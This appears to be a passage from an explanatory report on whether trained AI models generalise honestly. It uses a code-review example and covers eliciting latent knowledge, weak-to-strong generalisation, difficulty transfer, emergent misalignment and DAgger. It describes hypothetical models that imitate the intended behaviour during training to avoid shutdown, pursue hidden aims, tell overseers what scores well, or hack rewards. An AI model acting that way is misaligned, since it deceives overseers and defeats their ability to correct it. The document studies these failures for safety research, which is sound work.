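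Four rules might agree on every labelled change and still differ here.

| Rule | Why it fits D | Result on the 2,000-line change |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as the amplified overseer would | This is the intended rule | The model sends the change back because of the missing check |
| Give the verdict that will look right to the people checking | Checkers notice every fault in a short change | The model approves, because the colleague will see tidy code and passing tests |
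| Follow a surface feature | Sound changes in D all added tests, and faulty ones did not | The model approves, because the change adds tests |
| Pursue another aim, and imitate only while that serves it | Disagreeing with the engineer would have led to retraining | The verdict depends on the aim and on whether the model expects anyone to find the fault |

Three of these models might approve the same faulty change for different reasons. The one that follows a surface feature may never have detected the missing check, just as an image classifier may mistake a husky for a wolf because there is snow in the picture. A few labelled changes that have tests but are still faulty would expose this model. The model that aims to look right may have detected the missing check and approved the change anyway. Its verdicts should improve if the colleague spends longer on each one.

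A model with another aim is the hardest to test, because good behaviour during a test may serve that aim. Shah and colleagues describe a model that pursues an undesired goal but knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly, so it behaves exactly like the intended model throughout training. In their fictional example, a system learns to write useful pull requests because it aims to get people to click the "merge" button. It later finds that stealing money and bribing people works better. They call the story implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such an outcome. Such a model might also misbehave so rarely that random checks miss it.

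Amplification could help here. Shah and colleagues list it among the methods that use models to evaluate other models. Ideally, if a model has information that its own answer is bad, another copy has it too and can reveal it to the overseer. But if the copies share the hidden aim, they may withhold the information too.

### Why looking right may be easier to learn

Christiano's argument for worrying about the second rule starts with information that a model can represent but not report. Suppose a model is trained to predict what Alice will say. It may represent her thoughts in detail because that improves its predictions, but training checks only the predictions about her words. He calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if the simplest model that provides checkable information would also provide it, and inaccessible otherwise. For the company, whether the engineer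 will object to a change is accessible, but whether the change contains a fault that nobody will ever trace may not be.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. To predict checkable facts well, the model builds up a representation of what is going on, including facts that nobody can check.
2. To report those hidden facts, it needs something extra that translates its representation into answers people understand.
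3. Developers try to train this translation by rewarding answers that are correct where people can check them, and plausible and consistent elsewhere.
4. A model can earn the same reward by replacing every question with a different one: "Which answer will get the best score?" It already has the means to predict people, so this substitution may be simpler than the translation.

A weak model that made the substitution would do badly because it can't predict the people who score it. A model that understands people and its own training well could make the substitution and do at least as well as an honest model. So if Christiano is right, success with small models is poor evidence about larger ones.

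He supports this with a more general argument about simplicity. In a programming language that required every character to appear ten times in a row, a program that takes 1,000 characters in a sensible language would take 10,000. But someone could write an interpreter for the sensible language in, say, 2,000 characters and then add the 1,000-character program, for a total of 3,000. The shorter way to produce the same behaviour is indirect, because it first builds a better way to express rules.

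Christiano thinks training may do something similar. A network's inductive bias is a crude guide to what the world is like, and a reasoner that thinks about the world can arrive at a better one. The simplest way to fit the data may therefore be to learn such a reasoner and let it work out the answers. It would try to predict well, but perhaps only as a means to some other aim, and many aims would lead to good predictions during training. Training could produce the fourth rule this way. Christiano is unsure how serious the problem is in practice. The argument is clearest for idealised learners that search over all programs. Training a real network adjusts its weights gradually from a particular starting point, so it won't necessarily find the shortest program.

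### Reporting what the model knows or simulating a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the choice between honest and good-looking answers as a concrete training problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show after each plan. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake that looks the same on camera. The predictor must represent the theft in some form to predict the footage correctly.

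The developers add a part called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two reporters would do equally well:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what is there.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and reports that.

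The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever a person would be right, so their training loss is identical. After a theft that no person could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. A reporter can also go wrong in other ways. As *clarifying what elk is trying to achieve* notes, it could learn some other way of reasoning for itself that also answers every training question correctly.

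What the distilled model does depends on whom it simulates. If it accurately simulates the amplified overseer, it will send back the 2,000-line login change, as the company wants, but if it simulates the colleague with ten minutes to spare, it will approve the change. The engineer can't judge the 9,000-line payments change even with help, so a model that simulates the overseer will only reproduce a guess. The model might have detected the fault, but the company would never learn of it.

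Mistakes in the labels can make training favour a model that simulates the engineer over one that reports every fault it detects. Suppose the engineer wrongly approved 200 of the 20,000 labelled changes because of a consistent blind spot. The model that reports every fault would disagree with those 200 labels, a training error of 1%, while the model that simulates the engineer could learn the blind spot and match all 20,000.

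With perfect labels, the result depends on which reporter is easier to learn. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider two ways to favour the direct translator.

Penalising complexity may favour the direct translator over the human simulator when the predictor is small. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while the direct translator only has to match each human concept to something in the predictor. But as the predictor grows, its concepts may move further from human ones. A predictor that represents the vault as atoms needs a longer translation for "diamond" than one that represents it as solid objects. The complexity of the human simulator stays the same, so it may become the simpler of the two once the predictor is large enough.

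**Penalising computation** could favour the direct translator, because it can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning for every question. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find this more promising, provided the training questions require difficult enough reasoning. Otherwise, simulating a person may still take less computation than searching a very large predictor.

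Other fixes have similar problems. One proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator that sees only the video would ignore the rest of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains how a reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video.

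Giving the overseer more help means the two reporters start to disagree only on harder cases, but it may not remove the problem. A better-informed overseer can correctly label cases that would have fooled an unaided person, and a reporter that simulates the unaided person would get those cases wrong. But a reporter could simulate the better-informed overseer instead. Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that training may give the predictor some knowledge more efficiently than any process that builds human understanding step by step, so the predictor could still know things the overseer doesn't.

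These worst-case arguments are meant to find any plausible situation in which a training method fails, and they don't estimate how often such situations occur.

### The case for honest answers as the natural result

Many machine learning researchers expect a better outcome. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021) describes the simplest version of the idea, which is to train the model on questions that people can answer reliably and hope it learns to answer all questions honestly. The hope is that there is a simple way to translate what the model represents into words, which would make "say what you know" a natural rule for training to find. From seven years of conversations with researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large share of the optimists expected some version of this to work.

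He gives two reasons for doubt: the labels contain predictable errors, and a model that already predicts people could easily reuse that ability. A company can partly measure both. It can have a second engineer review a sample of labels for consistent mistakes. The second problem is a particular concern for language models, because their initial training consists largely of predicting text that people wrote.

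Evidence also suggests that the translation can be simple. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to identify the correct answer. Probes on the middle layers usually found it even when the model's output was wrong.

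A weighted sum is about as simple as a translation can be, so this result is evidence against the idea that translating is always harder than simulating. But the researchers knew the right answers. The questions also used concepts people already have, so the result doesn't cover knowledge for which people have no concept, the case that worries Christiano most. The result also shows that a model can represent the right answer and still output a wrong one after training that rewards wrong answers.

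On present evidence, it seems reasonable to hope the model will answer honestly about changes like the login library, where the engineer's labels are mostly right and the faults are familiar. That hope is a much weaker basis for trusting its verdicts on the payments change, because the labels there are more likely to contain mistakes and nobody can check whether the model has reported everything it detected.

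### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have begun to show how training affects which wrong goals models learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, compares two training objectives. The usual one maximises the average reward over the training environments. The alternative minimises the largest expected regret, where regret is the difference between the best reward an agent could have got and the reward it gets.

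Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and a shortcut fails on one training input in 1,000. The shortcut lowers the average score by only 0.001, so training may never correct it, but the regret on the inputs where it fails is the full point. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes the average score, but not when it uses the regret objective. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always reach the ideal solution. To use regret-based training in code review, the company would have to generate changes on which the shortcut fails and know the best verdict on them. It could do so for the login change but not for the payments change.

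*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a problem in language models similar to the one in CoinRun. The researchers trained models on correctly labelled multiple-choice questions whose answer was always option A, and the models learned to choose answers by position. The models' behaviour also changed on kinds of data not used in this training.

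The same paper cites a 2023 finding that models given examples in which the answer was always A wrote reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern, while their accuracy fell by up to 36%. A distilled reviewer's explanation for a verdict may therefore leave out the feature that decided it. The paper also cites Young (2026), who gave models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. Developers who can see the reasoning should read it as well as the answer, though it may also be incomplete.

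*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralization alongside emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow subject makes a language model behave badly on many others. The training data in such experiments include harmful advice and examples of cheating to earn a reward. Because these labels teach undesirable behavior, the experiments don't fit the definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback. But they show that a fault in a small part of D could affect answers on unrelated queries.

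The most systematic study so far is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). The researchers trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents again with another object. Finally, they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

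The agents' preferences between objects were largely consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

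Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had seen the reverse in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that the dominant feature in one system will also dominate in another.

The order of training also mattered. Agents kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even when the new goal didn't share the preferred feature. When both goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for it, and the agents learned less about whatever was new. Brown and Young then built a simple model of how preferences change during training. It predicted the agents' choices well from their training history, including for types of training sequence it had not been fitted to.

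Their agents were small networks in mazes, so the results may not carry over to language models. But distillation also trains a model in rounds, and the first rounds contain the simplest answers. If the company later adds long changes to D and all the sound ones again come with tests, the new labels could strengthen the reviewer's reliance on tests instead of teaching it to check how distant parts of a change work together.

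## Testing whether behaviour learned on answerable queries carries over

Developers can't test the code reviewer directly on the payments change, because nobody knows the right verdict. They can instead set up a similar situation in which they know the right answers but keep them out of training. A limited overseer labels the training queries, and a stronger reference labels the test queries, which the limited overseer can't judge well. The model's score on the test queries then shows how far its ability extends beyond what the limited overseer could teach directly.

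Suppose a junior engineer at the software company labels several thousand short code changes. A team of specialists then takes as long as it needs to judge 500 long changes that are too hard for the junior engineer. The company trains one copy of a model on the junior engineer's labels and another on specialists' labels for other long changes, then compares how the two do on the 500. Without the second copy, the company couldn't tell whether a low score meant that what the model learned from short changes hadn't carried over, or that the model couldn't review long changes whatever its training.

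### The share of the gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this design into a measurement that later studies have adopted. A small model plays the limited overseer, or supervisor, and a larger model, the student, learns from its labels. The researchers score the supervisor, the student and a copy of the student trained on correct labels, whose score is the ceiling. Then

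gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor).

The result is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, which labelled photographs for two newer vision models that had learned from unlabelled images.

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
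|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

For ViT-B/8, the share is (64.2 − 56.6) ÷ (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 ÷ 18.3, or about 42%. ViT-B/8 was more accurate than ResNet-50 but recovered a smaller share because its ceiling was much higher. A developer therefore needs both the accuracy figures and the share.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, and a strong model scores 75% before any training on the task, 78% after learning from the supervisor and 80% after learning from correct labels. The formula gives 18 ÷ 20, or 90%, although the model had 15 of those 18 points before training. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses the strong model's score without training as the baseline. That gives 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, which is a better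 guide to what the supervisor's labels contributed.

### Test inputs that separate the intended rule from its rivals

A model can recover most of the gap while following the wrong rule. Suppose the rule "approve changes that add tests" is right on 450 of the 500 long changes. A model that follows it scores 90%, and only the other 50 changes can show that it learned the wrong rule. The company should report the score on those 50 separately, and it should probably write more of them. CoinRun required the same kind of test, with the coin placed away from the end of the level.

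To detect a model that predicts its overseer's verdict, a test needs queries on which the overseer is predictably wrong. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by stating the supervisor's answer in each question, which made copying the supervisor trivial. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With another training method, it fell from around 80% to about 5%. The students had therefore done well on the original questions partly because they were bad at imitating a smaller model. Language models have far more training in predicting people, so a good result with a small model as supervisor may not hold when the supervisor is a person.

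### Christiano's test of honesty

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano proposed a test aimed at models that give people the answers they want to hear. It starts with a language model that can predict both English and French text but was trained on few translations. Researchers train it to accurately answer English questions about French sentences, using only some kinds of question, such as those about grammar and word meaning. Bilingual speakers then check its answers to a kind left out of training, such as questions about tone.

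The model must already represent tone in some way, because tone helps it predict the next word. If it answers questions about tone poorly, it is probably failing to report what it represents, which is the failure Christiano wants to isolate. But questions about tone may also be harder than questions about grammar, so he recommends comparing how two models answer the same kind of question when only one of them was trained on it.

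One proposal is to train the model on only three to five kinds of question, although models usually generalise better from a thousand. The number is small because going from questions people can answer to questions they can't is one large jump, and developers won't have a thousand similar jumps to learn from. Researchers could also hold out a language, or every sentence above a certain reading level.

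Christiano guessed that this plain version would fail. He had more hope for a version that also rewards plausible answers about tone. A person who knows no French can still reject an answer that translates a word when the question was whether the writer is angry or sad. Such checks rule out models whose answers miss the point, but not models that bluff convincingly. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

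A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The commenter expected plausibility training to make the answers much more plausible but only somewhat more accurate, which could hide the problem. Christiano replied that few ways of answering would stay consistent under every check, because doing so takes a lot of work, and that the truth might be the easiest of these to learn. The commenter thought a whole range would stay consistent, from complete honesty to answers that are often wrong. They did agree that a negative result would count against hoping that honesty generalises, but not against amplification.

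It is unclear whether anyone has run the test as Christiano described it. In a related study, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried various ways to make models honest when they make statements contrary to what they represent as true. Further training on general examples of avoiding deception was among the best methods, along with prompts that encourage honesty. This is encouraging because the examples were generic, but these models lied from the start, whereas Christiano's test is whether a model trained to answer some kinds of question honestly stays honest on another kind.

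A positive result on French might not carry over to other subjects. A language model's training text probably contains many honest explanations of French sentences and few convincing bluffs about them, so honesty may be unusually easy to learn there. Christiano therefore suggested a later test on a game such as StarCraft, using a model trained on no text about the game.

### What the experiments of 2023 and 2024 found

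Burns and colleagues used language models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident disagreement raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
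| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some narrow gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 points |

To reward disagreement, the researchers trained the student towards a mixture of two verdicts:

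target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict.

If the supervisor gives a change a 40% chance of being sound, the student's own verdict is "sound" (counted as 1) and α is 0.5, the target is 0.7. Training on this target favours the student's verdict over the supervisor's. This helps if the student already represents the right answer. If the student has learned a shortcut, the method could make it more confident in that shortcut.

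In these experiments the training and test questions came from the same source, and the weakness was in the labels. The experiments are therefore closer to the case where the overseer guesses at the payments change than to the case where the overseer leaves it out of D. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic, because the student models were poor at imitating small models and their initial training data probably included human answers to similar questions. The AlexNet experiment avoids the second problem.

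Models trained on easy chess puzzles with correct answers improved on the test set as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better, or slightly worse, than models without this training.

Hase and colleagues got a much better result on questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, the number of reasoning steps and how poorly smaller models did on a question. Their main model, Llama-2-70b, learned from correctly labelled easy questions and then answered hard ones. In most settings this recovered 70% to 100% of the gain from training on hard questions. Ten examples in the prompt were often enough, which suggests that the easy questions drew out knowledge the model already had. They couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions before.

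The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, prompts with eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gain, while prompts with third-grade questions recovered 57%. This experiment changes the inputs and keeps the labels correct, as the company does when it trains on short changes. It is a good stand-in for answerable queries that nobody has labelled yet, but a weaker one for the payments change, because Hase and colleagues needed reliable answers to score the test and could only use questions that people had answered.

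In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested whether models had learned the right goal. They built 69 distribution shifts for reward models, whose task here was to choose the response that better follows an instruction. Some shifts are simply large, such as from Python programming to American history. Others test whether a model chooses by that standard or by a rival rule, such as length. In one, the better response is always shorter during training and always longer in the test.

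A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on Python problems chose correctly on 84% of the history questions, but the targeted tests showed that it had not learned to judge whether a response follows instructions. After training on ordinary instructions, the model chose blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Across all the shifts, it chose the correct response 66% of the time and the response with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one most typical of its original training text, 70% of the time. Larger models did better on the large shifts, but on average they did no better on the targeted ones.

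For the 15 hardest shifts, the researchers compared several training methods. When training and test data came from the same source, LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that changes few parameters, reached 94% accuracy, and a method that looks for a direction in the model's activations reached 86%. The second method generalised better to the shifted data, but it was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. A developer who chose between the two by validation score would have picked the one that generalised worse. However, people can judge all of these tasks, and a model could do well on them by imitating human judgement, so success on them would still leave the payments change uncertain.

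### Weak labels and unfamiliar data together

Studies from 2023 and 2024 mostly tested poor labels and new inputs separately. A distilled model can be trained on poor labels and then used on new inputs, and more recent results for this combination are less encouraging.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on human preferences from one dataset. This model then labelled more comparisons from the same dataset to train a student with about 8 billion parameters. They tested both models on other datasets with the same general focus, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The datasets differ in their prompts, response style and how people labelled them.

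The net transfer score is the student's gain over its supervisor on a new dataset, minus any loss relative to the supervisor on the original dataset. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Student and method | Training dataset | Gain on that dataset | New dataset | Gain on the new dataset | Net transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary training | Anthropic Harmless | 1.48 | RAIL | 0.52 | 0.52 |
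| Llama, SEAM | HelpSteer3 | −15.67 | Anthropic Helpful | 9.95 | −5.72 |
| Qwen, ANCHOR | HelpSteer3 | 0.33 | UltraFeedback | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Qwen, ANCHOR | HelpSteer3 | 0.33 | Anthropic Helpful | −2.61 | −2.61 |

In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons based on general principles and the weak model picks the final label. In the example above, SEAM gained a lot on new data but did very badly on its training data. ANCHOR, the researchers' own method, penalises the student when its internal activations move too far from those of the original model. In the last two rows, the same student gained on one new dataset and fell behind its supervisor on another, so testing on one new dataset isn't enough.

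One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling on its own dataset, but had a net transfer score of −0.39 on another. A share this large can arise when that gap is small. For example, a gain of 1.23 points over a gap of 0.08 points would produce this figure. The company would be better off reporting the difference in accuracy in such cases.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels makes the student rely more on features peculiar to one dataset. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, which supports this explanation without proving it. Burns and colleagues had tried several ways to keep a student close to its original state, including LoRA and penalties on its weights, and saw no significant improvement. The two studies used different methods and different tests. Burns and colleagues mostly tested on questions from the same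 source as the training data, where features peculiar to that source do little harm.

The supervisor may also have to label inputs unlike the ones it learned from. In 11 of 19 such tests with corrupted images in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student ended up less accurate than its weak supervisor. Similarly, if the junior engineer at the software company learned the job on short changes and then had to label long ones, a strong model trained on those labels could end up worse than the engineer.

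Theory explains part of this. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the supervisor's accuracy and calibration limit what the student can achieve. A well-calibrated supervisor is right, for example, in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. A student that trains for too long also starts to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw this when the student was much more capable than the supervisor. Its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data.

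The 2025 analysis also proves that, in regression tasks (which predict a quantity) and under certain assumptions, a student can outperform its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. A developer can measure disagreement without correct labels, but disagreement alone doesn't show that the student is better, because a student that is worse than its supervisor also disagrees with it, as the corrupted images show. The developer would have to know that the assumptions hold, and unlabelled data can't establish that.

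*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards that the model generates for itself. Success depended largely on what the model was like beforehand. Some models quickly reached their highest reward by memorising correct answers that their written reasoning didn't support, and their performance on other problems stayed flat. Training on worked reasoning before the reinforcement learning restored generalisation.

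This result gives developers a reason to try including the overseer's steps in distillation, since the 2018 amplification design trains the distilled model, X, only on the final answers. However, the result comes from reinforcement learning and may not hold for a model that only imitates.

### Conflicting results on easy and hard queries

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute the optimistic view of training on easy questions. They took the answers of thousands of language models to six sets of questions and estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing:

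chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is 2 units higher. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together, so a question counts as hard when even strong models tend to get it wrong.

The researchers sorted the questions in each set into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training carried over less well as the gap in difficulty grew, and it sometimes left the model worse than before. Neither easy nor hard questions alone produced consistent gains across the whole range of difficulty.

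Kordi and colleagues list earlier studies with conflicting results. One found that training only on easy tasks can beat training on all tasks, another that the hardest examples work best, and a third that models do best on questions similar in difficulty to those they trained on. They think this is partly because different things are hard for people and for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another.

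This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried a model-based measure of difficulty and still got good results. The scoring method probably matters too. Suppose a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly without training, 51.5% after training on easy ones and 52% after training on hard ones. Training on easy questions has recovered 75% of the gain from training on hard ones, but the model has improved by only 1.5 points. Kordi and colleagues measure improvement over the untrained model, so they would record the same result as a small gain.

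In both studies, the benefit falls as the gap in difficulty widens. The company could reasonably expect labels on 200-line changes to help more when the model reviews 250-line changes than when it reviews 9,000-line ones. It could also reasonably add changes of intermediate difficulty where the engineer can judge them. Line count is a crude measure of difficulty, and counting how many of several existing models get a change wrong would be closer to what Kordi and colleagues did.

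Queries can also differ in form. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen models on 802 simpler cases of various procedures, such as making a plan. Most training methods improved performance on more complex cases in the same form. Training gave almost no benefit, and sometimes reduced performance, when the test presented the same procedures in a different form.

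Plain supervised fine-tuning was the only method that didn't help with the more complex cases. Ordinary distillation uses supervised fine-tuning, so the other methods' successes may not carry over to a distilled model. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, generalised best, but it needs a way to score the model's answers, and the company doesn't have one for the payments change.

A query can change form without seeming harder. Suppose all the labelled changes are in Python, and a team starts to describe its server settings in configuration files. The engineer may spot a missing security check just as easily in those files, but the experiment suggests that the model might not recognise it. The company should therefore test the model on known kinds of fault in new forms, as well as on longer and more complicated changes.

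### Faults that spread from narrow training data

In the experiments so far, models fail to apply good behaviour learned in training to a wide enough range of inputs. Bad behaviour can also spread far beyond the training task, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

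This matters for a code reviewer because an engineer who misses security flaws will label insecure changes as sound. The comparison is loose, though, since honest mistakes in a small share of the labels are different from a dataset made up of bad behaviour. It would be a stretch to infer that 200 mistaken approvals among 20,000 labels would have the same effect.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but affects some test questions more than others. They tried different learning schedules to find a model that had learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. A developer therefore shouldn't count on a different schedule to contain the damage, and correcting the labels looks safer.

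They could also use a model's activations on a test question before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This could help a company decide where to test most heavily. The training shifted the model's activations in similar ways on training and test questions, with moderate to high overlap. This may partly explain why training on code can affect answers about other subjects, although overlap alone doesn't show a causal link.

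Some bad behaviour seems not to spread in this way. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* argues that models can behave in ways that look dishonest without becoming dishonest in general. The essay suggests that whether the behaviour spreads may depend on whether the model represents it as sneaky or norm-breaking. If so, an engineer's honest mistake might do less harm than a label that approves a fault described in the accompanying notes. This is a guess, and it doesn't justify leaving known mistakes in D.

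A test on held-out code changes would miss this kind of damage, even if the changes were hard. The company can look for it by asking the model the same set of unrelated questions before and after distillation, including requests for harmful advice and questions about its own mistakes. People can judge most of these answers without help, so the check doesn't need a stronger reference.

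## Labelling the inputs the model will meet

The software company's engineer could judge many of the long code changes in D\* but has never received them. The company can address this directly by having the engineer label some of these changes and training the model on the labels. The model then no longer has to infer how to review long changes from short ones.

### Sampling from the deployment inputs

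Christiano explains the idea with forecasting. D holds forecasting questions from the past few years, and D\* holds questions about the years ahead. Suppose a person can learn everything useful from D, or at least from the part of it relevant to any one question. Developers pay people to study D and forecast the answers to randomly chosen questions in D\*. They then train a model to predict these forecasts and use it on the remaining questions. People judge how the past bears on the future, so the model only has to extend their forecasts to other questions from the same distribution, which is the i.i.d. case.

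The company could do the same by having its engineers review 1% of each day's 10,000 changes, picked at random. About 30 of these 100 changes would be long. If each long change takes four hours to review, the 30 would take 120 hours, a full day's work for 15 engineers. Reviewing all 3,000 long changes would take 1,500 engineers. The sample has to include changes the engineers would rather skip, or the model's hardest inputs will again be missing from its training data.

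The network's inductive bias still has some influence, so two networks with different designs, trained on the same sample, will disagree about some changes. But the company can now hold back part of the sample and measure how often each network is wrong on the real workload, which it couldn't do with short changes alone.

That measurement estimates average performance and can easily miss rare disasters. Suppose the company trains and tests a model on 10,000 labelled changes, then uses it on 100,000 more. If the model gives disastrous answers at random, on average once in 100,000 inputs, there is a 90% chance that the labelled changes include none and a 63% chance that the later ones include at least one.

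### Running the model to find its inputs

Developers can't sample D\* in advance when the model's actions determine its next inputs, as when the code reviewer asks programmers for revisions. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a training method from Ross and colleagues, collects these inputs by letting the model act.

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first model on the recorded situations and actions.
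2. The developers run the model and record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action the expert would have taken.
4. The developers add the new labels to all the earlier data and train a new model on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds and keep the model that does best in validation.

The expert can also make some decisions in early rounds, because a poor model may spend most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach. The expert's share of decisions has to shrink towards zero over successive rounds.

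Ross and colleagues tried this in a kart-racing game on a track the kart could fall off. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled pictures. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. An earlier method, which switches at random between the models from successive rounds, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

Their experiment with *Super Mario Bros.* shows where the improvement comes from. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A model trained only on the expert's play often got stuck right against obstacles, because its data contained no such situation. With DAgger, the model also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert labelled those situations and later models learned to get free.

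Labelling the inputs the model meets helps less when the model's outputs affect only a small part of its later inputs. In a handwriting task, the model read words letter by letter and used its guess at each letter to help with the next. Training it with the correct previous letter as input gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%.

### Why the cost can grow linearly

DAgger can lower the limit on the extra cost of a T-step run from T²ε to roughly uTε, where u is again the cost of one wrong action when the expert takes over immediately. The uTε limit comes from comparing runs in which the model acts first and the expert finishes.

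If the expert takes over from the model at step 41 of a run instead of step 40, the extra cost comes from one action by the model, in a situation the model itself reached. If the model departs from the expert in such situations with probability ε, that extra cost is at most uε on average. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end takes T such steps, so the total extra cost is at most uTε on average.

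DAgger is a way to find a model with a low ε in the situations it produces itself. In each round, the developers choose a model and test it in the situations it produces. A no-regret learner chooses models whose average loss over many rounds comes close to that of the best single model, chosen afterwards with all the data. If that average is low, at least one of the models must have done well in the situations it produced.

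For this to work, the class of models must contain one that matches the expert well across all the situations collected, and the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. Ross and colleagues' proof for DAgger also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks lack. The expert must also be able to recover from the model's mistakes. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u is as large as T and the bound returns to T²ε.

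In code review, u is small if a programmer can undo a bad revision in an hour, and large if the revision deletes customer records that nobody has backed up. DAgger learns by letting the model make mistakes. Those mistakes did no lasting harm in the kart game, which put the kart back on the track after every fall, but a company could not recover the deleted records.

### Continued training and low stakes

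New kinds of change will keep arriving after the company has deployed its model, so it can go on labelling a daily sample and retraining, but the model will learn each new kind only after a delay. Suppose the company labels a random 1% of 10,000 daily inputs, and a new kind makes up 5% of the traffic. It then gets about 5 labels of that kind a day. If the model needs 100 labels to learn the new kind, collecting them takes about 20 days, and the model answers about 10,000 inputs of that kind in the meantime.

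| Share of traffic | Inputs a day | Labels a day | Days to reach 100 labels | Inputs received by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 5 | 20 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.5 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 0.05% | 5 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

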